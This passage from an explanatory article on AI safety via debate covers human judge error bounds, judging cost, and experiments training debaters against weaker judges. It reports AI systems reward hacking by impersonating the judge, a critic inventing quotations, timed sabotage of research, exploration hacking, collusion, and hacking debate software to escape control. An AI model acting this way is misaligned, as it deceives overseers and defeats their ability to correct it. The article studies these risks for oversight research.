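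For the judge, Buhl and colleagues require human input that rewards correct answers "sufficiently reliably" on the questions people would be judging. Random errors should average out during training. Systematic errors must stay below some limit, both in people's answers and in how the model imitates those answers. If people are systematically wrong on 2% of questions and the model misrepresents their answers on 3%, the model could be wrong on up to 5%.

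They don't say what the limit should be, and they list "how low is low enough" as an open problem. The stability condition from prover-estimator debate gives a rough idea, because it lets the probability of error grow by at most a factor of *ρ* at each level. If people are wrong on each of the smallest questions with a probability of at most *δ*, then over *d* levels

P(the final answer is wrong) ≤ *ρᵈ* × *δ*

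Suppose *ρ* is 2 and the argument has five levels. To guarantee that the final answer is wrong no more than 1% of the time, people must be wrong on at most about 0.03% of the small questions at the bottom. If *ρ* is 10, meaning that one false subclaim in ten can overturn the answer, they can be wrong on at most one in ten million.

These are worst-case limits, and a real process might tolerate far more error. The small questions should also be easier than those in past experiments, because the trained judges of story debates, who were wrong 12% of the time, had to rule on whole debates. Still, the required accuracy depends heavily on how fragile the arguments are, so no single percentage can serve as the pass mark for human judges.

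To measure human error, Buhl and colleagues suggest trial debates on subjects such as mathematics, where researchers can compare the judges' answers with the truth. They acknowledge that the results may not carry over to subjects with no answer key, where researchers could look for known biases but might miss unknown ones. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) repeats a related warning from Irving and Askell that debate improves a judge's abilities only if the judge is good enough to begin with.

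Buhl and colleagues expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case. Their proposed improvements include giving judges better tools, choosing the right number and kind of judges, and letting debaters block questions that people tend to get wrong.

### Keeping errors few and harmless

An AI that was honest in training may behave differently once people rely on it, so developers keep training it during use to support claim 3. They use debates to evaluate every answer and action, and regularly update the AI with the same kind of reward as before.

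For claim 4, Buhl and colleagues assume that the AI uses each remaining error to do as much harm as possible. They then ask how many bad actions the AI would need to sabotage a research project, for example by faking data or hiding a bug.

Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run, with an error rate of 0.1%, and sabotage requires 50 errors in the same run. The agent will average ten errors per run, and if the errors are independent, it will practically never make 50 in one run. But an AI that chooses when to misbehave could make 50 errors in one run out of five and none in the others, which gives the same average. The error limit therefore has to hold within each run as well as on average. The resets are meant to stop the agent from coordinating across runs, but copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating.

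As an extra check on the final paper, a version of the model trained for this purpose debates it several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time. If a false paper has a 20% chance of passing each debate, independently of the others, its chance of passing five is about 0.03%. But a false paper that relies on something the judge always gets wrong will pass all five.

The argument doesn't cover high-stakes settings. An AI that needs only one opportunity to cause a disaster might wait for it, and retraining the AI afterwards would be too late.

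### How many judgements people must make

Human time is scarce, so the amount of judging matters too. In 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced a measure of it called Debate Query Complexity, the smallest number of bits (single yes-or-no marks) that a judge must read from the debate and the original problem to be sure of ruling correctly. The measure counts only what the judge reads, so the debaters can write as much as they like.

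In Kovařík and Carey's puzzle about whether an odd number of 100 switches are on, the debaters could only reveal switches, and a judge who had seen 90 of them still knew nothing about the answer. Alice could instead write "odd" or "even" after each switch from the second onwards, for the number switched on so far. If her last entry is wrong, at least one of her 99 entries doesn't follow from the one before it. Bob gives the number of that entry, which takes seven bits. The judge then reads the previous entry, the switch and the disputed entry, which takes three more bits, so settling the question takes ten bits in total.

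The main result is that, for every problem in a class called PSPACE/poly, the judge needs to read only log *n* bits, up to a constant factor, when the input has *n* bits. No problem outside the class has this property. The class contains the PSPACE problems that Irving and colleagues showed debate could settle, as well as some that require a short hint for each input size.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that a judge needs to read only about 20 bits to decide a debate about an input of *n* = 1 million bits. The number depends on how long the debate takes to check, and their method uses about 43 bits if that takes *n*² elementary steps instead of *n*. When the answer depends on every bit of the input, the judge can't read many fewer than 20, even by choosing at random what to read.

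A judge may need much longer than 20 seconds to read 20 bits. One bit might record whether an experiment had a fair control group, which could take an expert all day to decide. The theorem also assumes that the judge makes no mistakes, but a human who misjudges the one disputed step gets the whole case wrong.

The number of judgements stays small only if Bob knows where the flaw is. Li and colleagues studied a Bob who understands the structure of Alice's argument but doesn't know which part is false. In their protocol, each run has at least a 1/*ρᵈ* chance of catching a false answer. In their example with 66 of 99 papers, *ρ* is 4. If the argument has five levels (*d* = 5), that chance is at least 1 in 1,024 per run. About 4,700 runs, each with one human judgement, would give a 99% chance of catching the false answer. That is still a lot of judgements, but far fewer than the 9.5 billion needed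 to check every question at the bottom of the tree.

They also proved that a judge and an honest Bob can't do fundamentally better in this setting if they can only learn what a person would say by asking. A weak debater therefore takes more of the human judge's time. If Bob can find the flaw himself, one judgement may be enough, but otherwise people may have to make thousands.

Their protocol would also help with claim 1, because each AI does best by being honest whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, Bob's best strategy can depend on Alice's in complicated ways, which Li and colleagues expect to make training less stable.

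### Training two AIs against a weaker judge

If claim 2 is right, training AIs to win debates should make their answers more accurate. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues tested this on competition-style mathematics problems. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge stayed fixed during training and could solve about 66% of the problems on its own.

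In the standard method, the judge read Alice's solution and decided whether her final answer was correct. In the debate method, Bob (the same model with different instructions) criticised the solution first. The researchers also trained a model with the answer key to see how well it could do with perfect rewards. In the other two methods, they used the key only to measure the results.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
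|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a critique from Bob | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key, but this was an improvement of only about two points. The researchers calculated a 99.9% probability that debate's peak was higher, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent.

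The larger difference came after the peak, when Alice's rewards kept rising without Bob while her accuracy fell. This is reward hacking, in which an AI learns to earn rewards without doing what those rewards were meant to encourage. Alice began adding comments in which she posed as the judge or Bob. By 30% of the way through training, she did this about 90% of the time. The judge's written verdicts shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

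With Bob in the debate, Alice's accuracy remained close to its peak, and the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. This stability is probably more useful than the two extra points, because developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

Kenton and colleagues also checked whether training had settled by matching each AI with slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. Bob seemed to stop improving about 25% of the way through training, and Alice about 40%. This supports one premise of claim 1, but an AI that was holding back could look just as settled.

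In another test, they told Alice to give wrong answers. Training overcame the instruction, and her accuracy rose to about its usual peak. They call this a relatively mild test. An AI instructed to lie may still occasionally try honest answers and find that they get more reward, whereas an AI that was exploration hacking would deliberately avoid trying them.

### The hacking that remained

Debate didn't stop Bob from hacking the judge. The researchers told him to confirm correct solutions, and he often did early in training, but by the end he rarely conceded anything. He quibbled over whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. With longer word limits, he became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the debate.

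In a blog post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues argue that Bob's lies are acceptable as long as Alice's answers improve, because developers would keep only Alice's first answer after training. This is reasonable, but they admit that Bob's tricks don't inspire confidence. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, the critic's hacking got worse during training even as the answers became more accurate.

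The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. The weakened judge did worst with no critique, better with one, and best when Alice could also write a rebuttal. Alice's accuracy followed the same order. With the rebuttal, the weakened judge produced almost the same accuracy as the normal judge did with only a critique, but adding a rebuttal did not help the normal judge.

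The weaker judge therefore benefited more from extra debate, even though the AIs argued badly. Bob often invented quotations from Alice's solution, and Alice replied with accusations in capital letters, but her replies seem to have turned the judge's attention back to the mathematics.

In another experiment, the researchers rewarded Bob using the answer key. He learned to say correctly whether Alice was right fairly well when rewarded for that, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. It was easier for Bob to identify the truth than to get the judge to accept it, so a capable critic doesn't guarantee a high recognition rate *r*.

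No human judged any of these debates. A human might dismiss a solution that contains a fake message from the judge, but might also stop checking the algebra after dozens of problems. Kenton and colleagues note that their judge and debaters had similar designs and training, so people overseeing a superhuman AI could fail in quite different ways from their judge.

In their blog post, they also expect that in future models, not people, will provide the rewards for individual debates, while people write the rules, audit the results and improve the protocol. Buhl and colleagues have a model do the judging too, but theirs is meant to imitate human judges. The experiment doesn't show how well a model could imitate them, or whether an auditor without an answer key would have noticed that the judge was being fooled.

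### Does a critic improve a single verdict?

Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic helps a weak judge recognise correct answers, before any training on the judge's verdicts. They call this a narrower prerequisite of the safety case. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. The critic could agree or disagree with the proposed answer, and they compared this setup with a debate without the critic.

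They measured the judge's performance with macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, so a judge can't score well by approving everything.

| Debater | Judge | Task | Change with a critic, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
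| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The last two changes could easily be due to chance. The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions, so the size of the gain depends partly on how the instructions are worded.

In the three pairs that improved, judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 points less often and rejected right answers about as often as before. This is useful for training, because approving a wrong answer teaches the AI to repeat it.

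Judges in these three pairs gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time. This seems to conflict with the benefit that Kenton and colleagues found for their weakened judge. But Elasky and colleagues didn't train their debaters to win, and rebuttals may be more useful against a critic that has learned to bluff.

In the two pairs that didn't improve, the judges with a critic checked less of the work themselves. The smaller gpt-oss model did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

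People might do the same. A tired reviewer may assume that the checking is finished because a critic has already examined the answer. The safety case depends on judges testing the critic's objection, and researchers could count how often people do so in an experiment.

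## Mistaken inferences from one role to the other

The safety case for debate requires people to judge well, but it doesn't require them to out-argue an AI. Researchers and commentators have nevertheless drawn conclusions about how well people judge from evidence about how well they argue. Such an inference can be sound, but it needs an extra premise that often goes unstated.

### "AI out-argues experts, so people can't oversee it through debate"

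The closest published version of this inference is in Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the revised text of their persuasion study. They warn that AIs with bad goals could use persuasion to influence "the judgments of the humans tasked with auditing them". They cite five papers for this, including the 2018 debate proposal and Khan and colleagues' experiment with story debates.

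The warning is reasonable, and it claims less than the inference does, only that AI could sway auditors. But in Khan and colleagues' experiment, more persuasive AIs lowered judges' accuracy only in consultancy, and raised it in debate. An auditor who asks a single AI to explain its own activity logs is in much the same position as a consultancy judge. If a second AI examines the same logs and disputes the explanation, the auditor is judging a debate.

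Concluding that debate will fail requires assuming that whatever lets an AI beat human persuaders also lets a lying AI beat an equally capable honest one. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test this assumption, because no participant heard two AIs disagree.

Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* quotes the psychologist Tom Stafford, who draws an optimistic conclusion from the same experiments. He calls the result "good news for human reasonableness, not bad". He argues that if AI persuades by supplying more facts, what it can persuade people of depends on what the evidence supports.

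That would follow if listeners gave more weight to true claims than to false ones, and in these conversations they apparently didn't. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. But nobody was there to tell them which claims were wrong, so the result doesn't show how they would have judged a debate.

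In *Briefly thinking through some analogs of debate*, Tyre (2022) used public discussion among humans as evidence about AI debate. Simple false ideas often beat complicated true ones on social media and in the press. Tyre's example was a moral argument for the minimum wage that takes a few sentences to state but, in Tyre's view, a slim textbook to rebut. A long rebuttal also gives a dishonest opponent more to attack.

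People on social media can ignore a rebuttal, whereas a debate judge has to read it. The honest debater also has to defend only the step under attack. If the textbook has 300 sound steps, its length doesn't help the liar unless the judge would get one of them wrong. But if the judge would misjudge even one, and the liar knows which, the honest debater could lose every time. So the comparison with public discussion is a good reason to worry about judges' worst errors, but it doesn't show that debate fails. Tyre also considered the comparison suggestive and not decisive.

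### "A human champion beat a machine, so human oversight is secure"

Harish Natarajan's victory over Project Debater in 2019 does not show that humans can oversee AI through debate. It would show this only if overseeing an AI meant having a human argue against it before an audience that reliably rewarded the truth. Natarajan's audience voted on whether to subsidize preschools, a question with no agreed answer.

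A human debater who always won could even make oversight worse, because debate needs evenly matched debaters, whether they are AIs or people. Suppose Priya, a champion debater, argues with an AI about whether a dam needs repairs and wins whichever side she takes. When the AI correctly points out a crack, she persuades the judge not to believe it, and the AI loses its reward. Over many debates, the AI learns that it isn't rewarded for telling the truth.

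She would also run out of time. If training took 100,000 debates of one hour each, she would need 50 years of full-time work.

### "Human judges do well, so humans can keep up with AI"

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Carro and colleagues, human judges improved after reading debates and Claude Sonnet 4 did not, but Claude was still more accurate. Its accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (a drop that could be due to chance), compared with 57.6% for the human judges. Someone who read only the title might wrongly infer that people had outperformed AI. The comparison between human and AI judges isn't a fair one, though, because the models may have known many of the answers already. The results also aren't evidence of how well people would argue against Claude Opus 4.5, because no one in the study debated it.

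People can recognise the better case in a debate without being able to produce it themselves, so good judging doesn't show that they can keep up with AI. Researchers usually design their experiments around judges who couldn't have produced the better case. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes the standard approach, known as sandwiching, in which researchers choose questions that experts can answer and non-experts can't, then test whether a non-expert with AI help can match the experts. A high score is therefore the joint result of the judge and the debaters. Khan and colleagues' judges, for example, did far worse when they had to choose without a debate.

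Good judging of today's systems also does not guarantee good judging of stronger ones. Elasky and colleagues describe an experiment by Engels and others that measured oversight in four games: debate, the party game Mafia, finding hidden backdoors in code, and a war game. For a given gap in strength between overseer and AI, debate had the highest success rate. But in all four games, success became less likely as the AI grew stronger.

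### When persuasion does bear on judging

The strongest argument for a link between the two roles appears in the comments on a forum post, *Why I'm excited about Debate* (Ngo, 2021). The post was sympathetic to a theory that human reasoning evolved mainly for winning arguments, with speakers getting better at convincing people and listeners getting better at telling good arguments from bad. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, rejected the theory but agreed that persuaders and listeners had been in something like an arms race. He argued that people can therefore resist roughly as much persuasive pressure as other people can apply, and that an AI searching much harder for convincing arguments would eventually overcome their resistance.

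Yudkowsky imagined an AI that produces sentences for a person to rate, and described each rating as the sentence's true value plus the rater's error:

rating = value + error

Suppose value and error are independent and normally distributed around zero, with a variance of 1 for value and 10 for error. A sentence with a rating of 11 then has an expected value of only 1, and the other 10 points are error. The best-rated sentences are still better than average, but most of their apparent quality is error. The problem is worse if the AI can seek out the kinds of sentence that people misjudge most.

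If Yudkowsky is right, an AI that out-persuades world champions may already be applying more pressure than people can resist. The persuasion experiments are somewhat reassuring, because the AI's lead seems to have come from how much it said, which debate rules can limit, and not from arguments that no human could make.

Ngo agreed with Yudkowsky's argument and thought it was a reason to try debate, since an opponent might help people reliably judge more complex arguments. He expected debate to fail eventually, but hoped it would first help researchers find a better method.

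Much therefore depends on the opponent. Suppose that, in the model with *f*, *r* and *g*, the recognition rate *r* stays at 0.85 but a more persuasive liar lowers *g*, the chance of a correct verdict when nobody states the flaw, from 0.4 to 0.1.

| How often the honest debater states the flaw (*f*) | Accuracy with an ordinary liar | Accuracy with a more persuasive liar |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80.5% | 77.5% |
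| 20% | 49% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 10% |

The same increase in persuasiveness does three points of damage when the opponent is capable and 24 when the opponent is weak. The bottom row covers both a judge who hears only one side and two AIs that collude, so that Bob sees the flaw but says nothing. These inputs are invented, and the table doesn't account for the danger that a persuasive liar may also explain the flaw away after Bob has stated it, which would lower *r*. One-sided conversations can't show how often that would happen.

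Persuasiveness does this harm only when the AI argues for something false. If a doctor is about to prescribe ten times the right dose and the AI is correct, a more persuasive AI is better.

Persuasion and judging would be much more closely linked if skill helped liars and honest debaters equally. One commenter on Tyre's post expected this for complex questions, such as whether software is safe to run. A strong enough debater could then convince a person of either answer, so the verdict would depend on something other than the truth.

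Some evidence points against this. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that models were most persuasive when defending what they believed, and interprets this as evidence that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. That interpretation assumes the models' beliefs are true. A model that believes a false rumour might also defend it more persuasively than the facts. The paper also found that arguing against their beliefs could lead models to produce more elaborate, higher-quality arguments.

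A more direct test would compare how well an AI scores when it is honest and when it is deceptive. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) proposes such a measure, the agent score difference, which captures how far an oversight method favours truth-telling over deception. For example, an AI might score 60 when it tells the truth and 40 when it lies. If training raises those scores to 90 and 85, the AI has become far more persuasive, but the advantage of telling the truth has fallen from 20 points to 5.

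A debater can also mislead a judge without lying. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a judge may verify the right claim and still adopt an interpretation that the debater chose. For example, "the new alarm caught twice as many fires" is true if the new alarm caught two fires and the old one caught one. Bob can give the judge the numbers, but only if he realises that the phrase is misleading and has a turn left.

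### Training AIs to be convincing

Debate rewards an AI for convincing people, which seems likely to encourage manipulation. Irving and colleagues titled one section of their 2018 proposal "Training superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous!" They considered rewarding both debaters for honesty instead. But nobody can define honesty precisely enough in advance, so the AIs could collude on lies that fit together.

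They reply that debate also rewards an equally capable opponent for exposing the trick. Suppose Alice tries to manipulate the judge into doing something dangerous. They think one short sentence is unlikely to be enough, so the rules should keep statements short and give Bob a chance to warn the judge before Alice finishes. Developers might also notice something odd, such as an AI that suddenly wins every time it speaks first, but this wouldn't help if the first successful manipulation let the AI escape their control.

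The reply works only if Bob recognises the manipulation, gains by reporting it, and stays in practice at exposing lies. Irving and colleagues noted that Alice might hack the software that runs the debate so that both AIs win forever, which would remove Bob's reason to object. If both AIs become honest during training, they may forget how to expose lies, and one of them could then start lying again and win for a while.

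The judge has to believe Bob as well. Irving and colleagues suggested letting each AI see the other's internal activity, which would make deliberate lies trivial to discover "if not to refute". Bob might then know that Alice is lying and still be unable to convince a human judge. In the detective-story experiment, judges who correctly identified the manipulated side were no more accurate than the others.

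Competition between the debaters can't remove an error that the judge insists on making. Tyre compared this to a market in which people expect three times as much pleasure from a lollipop as they get. Competition drives the price down to the cost of production, but people still buy too many lollipops. Similarly, competing debaters will give a biased judge whatever arguments he or she finds most convincing.

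Charlie Steiner made a related objection under Ngo's post. Self-play works for Go because people know the rules and how to score a game, and need help only to search for good moves. In a moral argument, the score depends on human reactions, so a search for winning arguments will also find cases where those reactions are mistaken. William_S, another commenter, was more hopeful about arguments that debaters can divide into small steps, as in a mathematical proof, with a person judging each step separately. The AI could then answer harder questions without making any single step harder to judge.

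### Two meanings of "competitive"

When Irving and colleagues wrote that "we want safe approaches to be competitive with unsafe alternatives", they meant that an AI trained through debate should be about as capable as one trained without safety measures. Otherwise, developers would be less likely to use debate. In the question "Can humans stay competitive with AI?", "competitive" usually means able to match AI's performance.

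Suppose a company can train a coding model in two months without debate, or a noticeably worse one in four months with it. Debate would be uncompetitive in their sense even if the human judges never made a mistake. If the two models were equally good and took the same time to train, debate would be competitive even if no human could win an argument against either model.

Irving and colleagues thought debate might fall behind other ways of training AI for two reasons. An AI may need more capacity to argue for an answer than just to know it, and human feedback is slow compared with training in simulation, where an AI can practise without waiting for people. They thought debate might struggle to compete with pure simulation even if models did most of the judging in place of humans.

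They also gave two reasons for hope. Looking for objections to one's own answer is a good way to think, so practice at debate might make an AI more capable. And people may not want to rely on answers that an AI can't explain, in which case waiting longer for a trustworthy system could be acceptable.

The mathematics experiment at Google DeepMind weakly supports the hopeful view. Adding a critic slightly raised the model's peak accuracy, but an answer key, where one exists, still worked better.
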